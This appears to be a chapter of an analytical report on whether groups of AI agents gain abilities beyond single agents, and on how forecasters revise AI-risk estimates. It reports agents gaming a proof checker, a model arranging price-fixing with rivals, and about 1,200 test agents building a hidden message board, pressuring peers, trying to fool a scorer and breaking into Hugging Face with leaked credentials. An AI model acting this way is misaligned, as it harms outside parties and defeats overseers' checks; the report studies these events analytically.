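In METR's tasks, one agent works alone on a problem. When many agents share an environment, each has to plan around other actors, as the planning threshold requires. Forecasters disagree about whether the group can also do things that none of its members could do alone. If a thousand copies of a model can only do as much as one model working a thousand times as long, a group's success mostly reflects how much computing power it used. But if interaction adds ability, superintelligence could arrive before any single model is much smarter than a person.

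### Superintelligence as an organisation

Genewein and colleagues list large groups of agents as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence. A research institute can solve problems that none of its scientists could solve alone, and they think a group of human-level AIs might similarly outperform any of its members. Under their definition, a single superintelligence may consist of millions of instances.

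The argument is strongest if individual models stop improving at about human level. Companies could still run more of them each year. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that effective computing power grows tenfold a year, counting better chips, higher spending and more efficient software. They cite a finding that keeping chips improving at their historical rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. At tenfold growth a year, a company could multiply its artificial researchers by 18 in about 15 months.

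These agents could organise themselves as a company or trade with one another in a market. They could also work under much more central control than people can. Human organisations need layers of managers because nobody can listen to 10,000 employees, but an AI chief executive could come close to talking with all of them. Copies of one model can share what they have learned without teaching it to one another.

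A group of agents may get more done than a single agent without being more intelligent. Genewein and colleagues attribute the intelligence of human organisations mainly to working in parallel and to having members with different skills. Copies of a model can work in parallel, but it is unclear whether they can also benefit from having different skills, because today's "specialists" are often the same model with different instructions.

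Even identical agents can gain a lot by sharing discoveries. Suppose that a job needs five discoveries in a row, and an agent has a 10% chance of making each one. An agent working alone finishes one time in 100,000. If fifty agents work separately, the chance that at least one finishes is about 0.05%. If they share each discovery as soon as one of them makes it, the chance rises to about 97%. This example assumes that the agents fail independently. If one step needs an idea that no copy of the model can have, adding copies won't help.

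Genewein and colleagues call a similar worry the "abstraction barrier". They doubt that a model trained only on science from before Newton could reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack the necessary concepts. They suggest that a large group of agents might reach superintelligence even if this barrier held back each member. It isn't obvious how, unless the group could do without new concepts or get them from experiments. Adding agents doesn't always make experiments faster.

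They also list more familiar obstacles, including shortages of data, money and energy, ideas that get harder to find, and a deliberate slowdown. Communication takes up more of the budget as a group of agents grows, and a mistaken belief can spread from one agent to the rest. A large group's work is also harder to evaluate, because the group is more likely to find a flaw in the scoring system.

Hammond and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) sorts the ways such groups fail into three types. In miscoordination, agents that want the same thing get in each other's way. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to reach a compromise that would suit them all. In collusion, agents cooperate when people need them not to. One case study covers suspected collusion between pricing algorithms in the German petrol market. Those algorithms are far simpler than today's agents, so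 agents can collude while far below the planning threshold.

### Shops, a conference and a social network

Simulated businesses are the easiest place to watch agents deal with rivals. Vending-Bench, which Andon Labs introduced in 2025, has a model run a simulated vending machine for months. The model finds suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Each job is easy, but a mistake in one affects the others. In the original tests, the best model earned more on average than the human baseline. But every model failed in some runs, often because it misread a delivery date or forgot an order, and models rarely recovered from these mistakes.

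In the competitive version, several models run machines in the same place and can write to one another. Andon Labs reported in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, persuaded its rivals to fix prices. This is planning around other actors over many steps, but price-fixing is an old business practice, and the model's training data certainly included descriptions of it.

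Genewein and colleagues describe a case in which researchers had a group of agents prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. Other agents learned of the trick and began to use it too. But some agents objected unprompted. They pointed out the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, which shows that objections can spread through a group as well as tricks. These agents had no power to stop the cheating, but the researchers think they could have contained it if they had been able to punish it or call in a human.

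Public experiments are less artificial, but it is harder to tell how much people steered the agents. In AI Village, which the non-profit Sage started in April 2025, several models each had a computer and shared a chat room while the public watched. The agents raised about $2,000 for charity in their first project, but Sage had chosen the goal, and viewers could at first advise them in the chat.

Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026, was supposed to be for AI agents only. Posts about a new religion and about hiding from humans attracted a lot of attention. The security company Wiz then found that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, and that the site couldn't check whether an AI had written a given post. Some of the posts may well have been spontaneous, but outsiders couldn't tell which, so Moltbook is poor evidence that agents planned anything.

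### The attack on Hugging Face

The evidence is much better for the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, because investigators could read the agents' messages to one another and much of their reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt studied about 1,300 transcripts over six days at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

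OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without internet access. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

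On 8 July an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages for other agents in a shared service meant for installing software, and it asked for help. Three hours later 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, which would have been enough to pass the test. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and concluded from it that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not included that check, so hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around a check that didn't exist. They tried to replace the programs they were supposed to attack, tamper with their own records and learn how the scorer worked.

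The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search. On 10 July an agent found working login credentials that other people had exposed online and shared them. The next day agents found flaws in Hugging Face's systems, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of the company's production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running at the same time, and investigators couldn't establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July, and OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in a week later.

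OpenAI says that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues think that most wanted to understand the scorer. They looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that about 60 were mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. An AI model made these classifications, and the investigators did not check them in detail. They also say that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something useful.

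An agent that breaks into another company to learn how its examiner thinks, so that it can later make a false answer look honest, is planning further ahead than one that takes the obvious shortcut of stealing an answer key. It is also using a model of the examiner. These agents' model of the examiner was wrong, but they were still planning around an overseer.

### What the group could do that one agent couldn't

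Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even in a very long run. Their best example comes from the agents' attempts to study the scorer. An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so it can't observe the scoring and then try again. Some agents near the end of their budgets left behind small programs that would post reports to the message board once scoring began, when only other agents could read them. One report showed the beginning of the command that started the scorer, and later agents used it to design better experiments.

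These experiments depended on agents making sacrifices for the others. An agent that ran one risked permanently breaking its own task and gained nothing if the experiment succeeded. "Recruiters" looked for agents with little time left and sometimes pressured them. When one agent hesitated to throw away its remaining budget, a peer reminded it of its promise and argued that the information would help hundreds of others. The agent appears to have then gone ahead with the experiment.

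The agents also divided up the work. One of them sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work traceable to it. It had taken over from the agent that started the message board. That earlier agent was working on the same task with a smaller budget and passed on its notes. So a plan could outlast the agent that made it, which is one way a group can get past its members' limited time horizons.

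But much of the coordination was bad. One agent asked whether anyone wanted to veto a risky action and gave the others about 40 seconds to reply. Another accidentally impersonated a peer. After that, agents began to sign messages cryptographically, and at least 19 posted keys, but one seems to have acted on a signature without checking it. These failures all fit Hammond and colleagues' definition of miscoordination. There was little open conflict, and the investigators saw hardly any free-riding. From OpenAI's point of view, the main failure was collusion.

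The group also had mixed success at correcting its own errors. When some agents' computing environments restarted unexpectedly, one theory was that they lacked memory, and agents dropped it after others reported counterexamples. The false belief about the scorer seems to have lasted through all the days the investigators studied. An agent couldn't test it by submitting the flag and reporting its score, because submitting ended the run. Asking more agents didn't provide an independent opinion, because their knowledge came from the same paper and nearly all of them were copies of one model.

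The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer. OpenAI's report says that the group "successfully completed its objectives", which is true only if the objective was to get into Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. Finding out would require comparing agents working together with agents working separately on the same total budget. The incident shows that interaction can make some new things possible, but not that 1,200 agents together were generally more capable than one.

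The investigators warn that the summaries of the agents' transcripts may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the group was. The transcripts were far too long for the three of them to read, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying.

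### Copies, a test and an unlocked door

On some readings, the incident looks much less significant. About 95% of the agents were copies of a single internal research model, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. They understood one another's cryptic messages partly because they were so alike. A copy with roughly the same goals is much easier to deal with than a competitor, so the incident only partly meets the threshold's requirement about other actors. Hugging Face's staff were opponents in principle, but the agents had almost no contact with them until 13 July. When Hugging Face then revoked the agents' access, one of the remaining agents guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait. That is a poor response to an opponent, although the agents that had led the attack had already stopped running.

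The agents did more than the test asked, although their final goal came from it. The instructions allowed only one specified flaw, and Wijk and colleagues later found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. Some questioned whether it was ethical, and at least one refused to take part. Another considered sending a researcher a polite email to ask for access to a dataset, but worried that this might count as manipulation and asked the group first. Ethical concerns stopped that plan, but they rarely stopped anything else. Nobody has reported that the agents wished to harm Hugging Face, and Fortune (2026) quoted one of its employees, Adrien Carreira, who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved rather cautiously. The planning threshold requires an agent to make its own plan, but not to choose its own final goal, and OpenAI gave the agents no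 plan that involved Hugging Face.

OpenAI's defences had also been weak for some time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents in the same test, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop it. If they had, the attack would probably not have happened in July. The date of the incident is therefore not good evidence of when AI became able to do such things. But the agents got out partly by finding previously unknown flaws, which takes skill even if the people around them were careless. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* says the company concluded that its alignment had failed as much as its security.

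To measure what the models could do, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that its customers' agents have. In preliminary experiments afterwards, the usual software and instructions cut the agents' tendency to break into other systems during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. With these safeguards, a similar attack by a customer's agent is much less likely. But the agents still have the ability to attack, so these results matter less for judging capability. AI companies also have to test their newest models without safeguards, so their own developers may be the people most exposed to such behaviour.

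OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. Unsanctioned behaviour in tests isn't rare, though that exact combination may well be. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%) in its own tests on the live internet. Wijk and colleagues also mention improvised message boards in incidents with other companies' agents.

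### How much of the threshold the group met

The attack had many steps that depended on one another, and it lasted days. It is better evidence of long planning than the UK institute's simulated network attack, because nobody had laid out a route into Hugging Face. The agents chose the target, found the way in and changed their plans when something failed. But no single agent planned the whole attack, and many joined whichever project was already under way without thinking much about it.

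Novelty is harder to judge, because the agents had probably learned some of their habits in training. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an approved tool. In May, agents in training began to leave notes for one another in the same shared service, and OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded such improvised channels. The main model in the attack had trained during that period, so the idea of a message board was not new to its copies when they started one in July, although their method was. Mailboxes, signatures and votes to stop an action are also standard in computing. The scorer experiments seem more original, since they exploited an odd feature of this one test that let an agent send information to others after its own run had ended.

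The incident is weakest as evidence of generality. Everything the agents did well was hacking or programming, where models were already strongest. They dropped the idea of emailing a researcher, so the incident provides little evidence of how well they could have persuaded people. Vending-Bench and AI Village cover more ordinary work, such as selling snacks and raising money, and agents' results were much less impressive. No group of agents has yet shown the same persistence and division of labour in a business with real competitors, who would notice the plan and respond.

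## How far passed markers have moved forecasts and risk estimates

Passing a marker shows that AI has an ability, but how far a forecaster should then change her risk estimate depends on what she expected beforehand and what she thinks has to happen before that ability leads to harm. Two people can therefore agree about everything the agents did at Hugging Face and still disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Researchers have asked forecasters in advance how far they would change their estimates, and a few forecasters have publicly explained why they changed theirs.

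### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an experiment with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call eleven of them sceptics. Nine of these were superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of predicting events. The other eleven were "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers, many of whom were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in 2025.

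Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse of civilisation lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. They then spent eight weeks reading, arguing online and meeting an opponent by video every two weeks. In these calls, each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

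The median concerned participant's estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the median sceptic's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate contributed little to this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because of how seriously governments and the public had begun to take AI after the release of GPT-4.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result very well, because in a final survey each side could list the other's best arguments roughly as that side would have put them. Such results aren't unique to AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that when scholars who had worked with an intellectual opponent were asked whether either of them had changed their beliefs, about 34% described some change, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated.

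Still, the Institute picked these people because they disagreed, so we can't infer opinion in general from the gap between them. Nobody has shown that anyone can accurately forecast technology 77 years ahead.

### What a crux is worth

The search for cruxes was the more useful part of the experiment. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas, and the Institute turned the best into questions, nearly all of which will have an answer by 2030. For each question, participants estimated the probability of a "yes" and the risk of catastrophe given a "yes". The researchers calculated the risk given a "no" from those two numbers and the participant's overall risk estimate.

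Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary forecaster, Alice, who puts the risk at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and she would raise her estimate to 28% if that happened. Her two possible estimates, weighted by how likely each outcome is, must average 20%, so she would have to lower her estimate to 15.7% if it didn't happen.

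The value of the question to Alice is the distance she expects to move:

Value = 0.35 × D(28%, 20%) + 0.65 × D(15.7%, 20%)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new probability is from an old one:

D(new, old) = new × log(new ÷ old) + (1 − new) × log[(1 − new) ÷ (1 − old)]

With base-10 logarithms, the two distances are about 0.0080 and 0.0027, and the question's value is 0.0045. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.217 to her, so the question provides about 2% of that value. The researchers chose a logarithmic scale because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

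Two per cent is close to what the best questions achieved for a whole group. Even when the researchers chose each person's single most valuable question, the median was only 5.3% of the maximum for the concerned group and 9.5% for the sceptics.

The table gives the median answers to some of the questions. Medians in the same row can come from different people, so they don't have to add up as Alice's numbers do.

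| By 2030 | Concerned: chance of yes | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of yes | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator finds dangerous autonomous abilities | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
| AI writes and deploys better AI-writing software unasked | 10% | 30% / 20.7% | 2% | 0.21% / 0.10% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10% | 20% / 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
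| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

AI has since proved open conjectures in mathematics. Whether or not those proofs meet the exact terms of the Institute's question, participants' 2023 answers may explain why the proofs didn't change many minds about risk. Neither group expected such a proof to change its risk estimates much, and the median concerned participant expected to become slightly less worried.

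The last row shows a different obstacle, which is that the effect of a passed marker depends partly on who announces it. If respected alignment researchers became much less worried, the concerned group would too, but the median sceptic wouldn't move at all. The sceptics' most valuable question was whether superforecasters would become more worried. Participants probably assumed that if people whose reasoning they trusted had changed their minds, good evidence must have turned up.

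### If an evaluator finds the abilities

The question that seemed best able to bring the two sides together was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models could devise effective strategies for replicating on their own, acquire resources, and avoid being deactivated "in the wild". It was expected to reduce disagreement more than any other question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The runner-up ranked first for only seven pairs.

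For a typical pair, the evaluator's result still wouldn't remove much of the disagreement. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk at 0.20%, and Yael, who was concerned, put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If the evaluator finds the abilities, Blake would move to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, widening the gap to about 30 points. If it doesn't, Blake would move to 0.196% and Yael to 19.4%, narrowing it to about 19. Blake thinks there is a 15% chance that the evaluator will find the abilities, and Yael thinks there is a 31.5% chance. The researchers combine these into 22.17% by taking the geometric mean of the odds.

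Weighting the two gaps by that probability gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than at the start. (The published figure is 21.48, apparently because the researchers found a 5.35% reduction on their logarithmic scale and applied it to the original gap.) The gap narrows only if the evaluator finds nothing. If this marker is passed, Blake and Yael will disagree more than they do now.

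The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake, going from 0.1% to 1%. By Bayes' rule, that means treating the finding as about ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Few single observations are such strong evidence. The sceptic's estimate would still be low because it started so low. Somebody who started at 25% and gave the finding the same weight would end at about 77%.

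The concerned participants did not do this, and their median after a yes was 25%. They had already considered the finding reasonably likely, so they would learn less from it. Some thought it would mean less time to prepare. Others found it mildly reassuring, since it would show that evaluators were doing their job and might lead governments to act.

James, a sceptic, said he wouldn't worry much because the model might barely have the abilities, it could meet the question's conditions without harming anyone or improving itself, and the news would probably make people work harder on safeguards. These are fair points about a laboratory finding, but they would be weaker if a model had already escaped and stayed free.

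The Hugging Face attack doesn't settle the question, because the agents acquired resources by using other people's login credentials but didn't evade deactivation: Hugging Face locked out those still running. People may also disagree about whether a future case qualifies. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on LessWrong complained that one of the detailed criteria was much harder than the others, because a frontier model needs specialised hardware and humans would need a team of engineers to do what the criterion requires.

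Answers to another question give a further reason not to rely too heavily on these numbers. The question was whether AI would kill large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on it, their median risk estimate if the events happened was 37%. When they spent an hour, it was 17%, which was lower than their estimate if the events never happened. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%, presumably because some participants imagined that the deaths would alarm people into acting in time, while others imagined that people would already be losing control of AI.

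People can also change their estimates for reasons they didn't expect. Concerned participants mostly expected new policies to have little effect on their estimates, but the main reason they gave for changing them during the project was policymakers' growing attention to AI.

### Revisions after GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6

Forecasts of when AI will reach some level have moved more visibly than estimates of catastrophe. The direction hasn't always been the obvious one.

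After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Greenblatt lengthened his timelines for the full automation of AI research and development. At the start of the year he had given it about a 25% chance of arriving by the start of 2029 and a 50% chance by the start of 2033. He lowered these to about 15% and 45%, even though he reckoned that time horizons were growing faster than their historical rate, because he had thought even faster progress quite likely. He had taken seriously the possibility that models would reach eight-hour tasks by then, but GPT-5's time horizon was a little over two hours.

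He thought full automation by 2029 would probably require AI to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028, which he considered about 25% likely. He then expected more than a year to pass before AI could do all research engineering, and perhaps another three to eighteen months before it could do the rest of the research. He says he differs from Daniel Kokotajlo mainly in expecting a longer wait after AI can complete month-long tasks and in giving a lower chance (10–15%, against Kokotajlo's 35%) that horizons will start growing much faster before AI reaches that point.

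One commenter reasonably asked whether Greenblatt was reading too much into a single model, since OpenAI might have been trying to make GPT-5 cheap to run rather than as capable as possible. Later measurements are mixed. To reach month-long tasks in time, the time horizon would have to double every 96 days on average. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2024 is slightly shorter than that, but the UK AI Security Institute's estimate for the 80% horizon, the measure he was using, is longer.

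In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best model's 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. A month later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra then raised her guess for December to more than 100 hours in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

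She didn't take the 12-hour figure literally because the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. She was more impressed that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least once. Each of the 19 was estimated to take people over eight hours. Going from 12 hours in February to 100 in December would require a doubling about every 3.3 months, which is fast but broadly consistent with METR's recent estimates.

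She also suspected that further increases in task length get easier to achieve, because most very long projects can be divided into shorter tasks. If agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks and keep good records, they might manage projects of almost any size. She doubted this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly could itself take two months.

Her expected time horizon more than quadrupled, but her forecast for an event that matters more for superintelligence hardly changed. In January she had given a 10% chance that by the end of 2026 AI would do all AI research, including coming up with the ideas, with no need for humans. Other forecasters told her this seemed a bit high, but after Opus 4.6 she again thought 10% was about right.

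She thinks full automation also needs research judgement and creativity, at which AI still seemed worse than people, and a result on software tasks is weak evidence about those. But she did become less confident in ruling out full automation soon, writing that for the first time she could see no solid trend that implied it wouldn't happen. Even so, 10% within the year was a far more aggressive forecast than Greenblatt's 15% by the start of 2029, made six months earlier for nearly the same target.

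### A promise to become worried

Both of them revised forecasts they had already put into numbers. In spring 2025, two people made looser commitments in the comments under *AI 2027*. One doubted the scenario and the other expected AGI soon, and they quickly identified METR's trend as a crux. The one who expected AGI soon said their timelines would lengthen significantly if horizons for coding agents fell behind the trend. The sceptic said he would become very worried that AGI was near if the trend continued.

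The test came almost at once, when METR found that OpenAI's new o3 was ahead of the trend. The sceptic reported the result himself and accepted it as some evidence that the trend would hold, though he hadn't expected it to fail so early. But he wanted to see gains across the board, and on one set of tasks o3 looked no better than an older model. The improvement in o4-mini seemed to come from a single task, and he wondered whether OpenAI had trained it specially for that task. The reply was that o3 had probably lost points on the first set by trying to cheat, and that the set contained very few tasks.

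So he partly followed through. He was honest about the direction of the evidence, and his questions about relying on so few tasks were sensible. But neither of them had said how long the trend had to last or what probability "very worried" meant, which left room to ask for one more confirmation. The measured horizon rose from about an hour and a half for o3 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, which should have been enough on the plain meaning of what he said.

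People also disagreed about what the cheating showed. It might suggest that models are clever enough to be dangerous, or that they make things up and can't keep track of reality through a task with many steps. A forecaster who holds the first view will shorten her timelines, and one who holds the second may well lengthen them.

### From ability to danger

The sceptics and the concerned participants in the Institute's experiment largely agreed about how capable AI would become. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The arrival of such an AI could therefore do little to explain why the sceptics put the risk of catastrophe at 0.12% and the concerned group put it at 20%.

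Part of the disagreement is about speed. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Many sceptics expected slow progress in robotics and a long tail of jobs that would still need people.

But to cause harm, a capable AI must also be inclined to do so, get an opportunity, and overcome any safeguards. Modest differences at each step multiply, as in Carlsmith's chain of premises. Suppose one person gives each of these three conditions a 50% chance, given the ones before, and another gives each a 10% chance. The first puts the risk from a capable AI at 12.5% and the second at 0.1%. Both estimates already assume that the AI is capable, so demonstrating that it is doesn't bring them closer together.

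Sceptics doubted that an AI would be inclined to kill everyone, because it could have countless goals and few of them require that. Blake pointed out that people kill the cockroaches in their homes, but nobody tries to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. The concerned replied that an AI might remove people without hating them, since people might compete with it for resources or try to switch it off. Sceptics also thought the drawbacks of deception would outweigh its benefits for an AI. The agents at Hugging Face are awkward evidence for both sides, because they were willing to spend days trying to pass off false answers as honest ones but gained nothing from it.

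The median sceptic's risk estimate would be 0.75% if superforecasters came to think that a technology capable of wiping out humanity would very probably exist by 2100, and 0.19% if they did not. The concerned group's median would be 25% either way. The groups differed because the sceptics doubted that anything could kill everyone, whereas the concerned group seem to have assumed that a sufficiently capable AI would find a way. Some of them thought it could bribe or blackmail people into doing the physical work.

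The sceptics also had more faith in safeguards. They gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely deployed, perhaps because people had decided against it, compared with 4% from the concerned group. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* adds that sceptics generally see the world as more resilient. OpenAI found that ordinary safeguards made its agents over 100 times less likely to break into other systems, which gives the sceptics some support, although the company had switched those safeguards off when the attack happened.

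The gap also depends heavily on what counts as danger. When the Institute also counted a halving of the population and a severe fall in human well-being, the median estimates for the years before 2100 were 35% in the concerned group and 7.6% among sceptics, less than a fivefold difference. Over the next thousand years, they were 40% and 30%. Many sceptics considered even their own low estimates worryingly high.

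A poor record of forecasting capabilities needn't discredit a low estimate of risk, then, but it should reduce the forecaster's credibility somewhat. In the Institute's earlier tournament, held in 2022, superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030. It happened in 2025, ten years before the superforecasters' date and five before the experts'. These errors are a good reason to discount arguments for low risk that depend on AI arriving slowly, but they have much less bearing on whether an AI would want to hurt anyone.

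Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary discussed why the concerned group relied so heavily on theory. One suggested that anyone predicting a break with history has to, because there are no precedents to cite. Another thought this was probably right, but replied that if a long argument can't persuade smart people chosen for their good predictions, it probably isn't strong enough to outweigh the poor record of long arguments about the future. However, the sceptics' forecasting record is mostly on questions that resolve within a couple of years, so it is weaker evidence that they can forecast as far ahead as 2100.

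People who agree that AI has become enormously powerful might still disagree about whether to raise or lower their risk estimates. All 22 participants considered how the risk of catastrophe would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten said it would be higher, eight said it would be lower, and four said it would be the same. Some of those who would worry less reasoned that people must have learned to control an AI before they could get that much useful work out of it.

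## Attempts to fix markers in advance

Researchers and companies have tried to decide in advance which AI abilities to watch for and, in some cases, how to respond to them. Some of these attempts are now old enough to check against what happened.

### Canaries

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) describes a way to find early warnings in AI research, like the canaries that alerted coal miners to bad air. Cremer and Whittlestone were dissatisfied with surveys that ask experts when human-level AI will arrive, because these show that experts disagree, but not why, or what would change their minds. Projects that track AI progress, meanwhile, record many measures without working out which ones matter most.

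Their method starts from an event that people want to be warned about. Researchers ask experts what stands in the way of it, asking each only about her own field. A machine-learning researcher describes the limits of the methods she uses, and a psychologist describes human abilities that machines lack. Each limitation becomes a milestone. The experts then map the milestones and connect them with arrows. An arrow from A to B means at least that progress on A allows further progress on B. The canaries are the milestones with many outgoing arrows, along with any that are the only route to something important.

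A canary of this kind is most informative while AI still lacks the ability. If human-level AI requires that ability, a forecaster who knows that AI lacks it can rule out human-level AI for now. Once AI gains the ability, the forecaster learns only that one obstacle is gone, and the others might take decades to overcome.

Cremer and Whittlestone also accept that some canaries could unlock very rapid progress, leaving little time to prepare after the warning. They would still set a low bar for calling something a canary, because missing a real one would be worse than watching a false one. They also admit that a good map of the route to advanced AI might help people build it sooner.

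### Thirty-four milestones

Cremer and Whittlestone illustrated the method with interviews that Cremer had held with 25 experts from computer science, neuroscience and other fields. The event was the arrival of AI that performs like an average adult on the cognitive measures that matter for economically relevant work. The interviews produced 34 milestones. Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows themselves, without the group discussion their method calls for, and describe the map as far from definitive.

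The table sorts the milestones by their apparent status in late 2026. Many placements are debatable, because each definition is about a sentence long and doesn't name a test.

| How it looks | Milestones |
|---|---|
| Probably passed | Grammar; reading comprehension; answering questions about images; mathematical reasoning; common sense; concept formation; analogical reasoning; breaking tasks into parts; adapting decisions to context; proposing and testing hypotheses; self-directed exploration; working out what to value under newly given rules |
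| Passed in some settings | Causal reasoning; object permanence; applying lessons across fields; learning from little data; flexible memory; reinterpreting old information; positing unobservables; estimating uncertainty; learning how best to learn; designing neural networks; learning in simulation; learning where data are scarce; learning from changing data; scaling up without disproportionate cost; choosing a measure of success that captures the intention; navigating brittle environments |
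| Not passed | Continual learning; people's ability to interpret what happens inside a network |
| Hard to judge from behaviour | Abstract representation; variable binding; disentanglement; conscious perception |

"Navigating brittle environments" is the closest of these to the planning threshold. It means coping with complex, irregular surroundings that give no clear or quick rewards. The definition doesn't include other actors.

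Cremer and Whittlestone picked out three canaries. The first was variable binding, a way of representing the world that lets a system separate a scene into its components and attach symbols to them. They expected grammar, mathematical reasoning and flexible memory to depend on it. The second was flexible memory itself. The third was "positing unobservables", the use of concepts that aren't visible in a scene, such as number or intention.

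Grammar does not seem to depend on variable binding. The renamed Blocksworld problems are close to a test of variable binding, since the solver has to attach a meaning to a word like "pred7" and reason with it. In 2024, ordinary language models wrote perfectly grammatical English but failed nearly all of these problems. If that test is fair, the models learned grammar before they had the ability that was supposed to make it possible.

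The map was more accurate about flexible memory. Cremer and Whittlestone reasoned that an agent has to remember its actions when their rewards come only much later, so memory should help it in brittle environments. GPT-6 Astra did far better on the ARC-AGI-3 games when the harness kept its earlier reasoning. But that memory came mostly from software around the model, so somebody watching for a breakthrough in how neural networks store knowledge could easily have missed the advance.

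### What 25 researchers would watch for

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and asked what would change their minds. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The team had invited 182 people and found some through recommendations, so these proportions may not hold for researchers in general.

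Coding was the most common milestone, with eight mentions. A professor in China said he would look for a model that writes 10,000 lines of entirely correct code, because it could rewrite most of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building neural networks. The agents that moved Bun to another programming language wrote over 50 times as much code. Whether they passed his test depends on how literally he meant "entirely correct", since human programmers rarely write a large program without errors.

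Others would track the length of tasks AI can complete. One company researcher was waiting for a time horizon of 40 hours. He thought it might take another five doublings at about four months each, which would have put it in spring 2027. By February 2026, METR's estimate was already about 12 hours, less than two doublings from 40. AI then became too capable for METR's tasks to measure, so it might have passed 40 hours in mid-2026 without anyone being able to confirm it.

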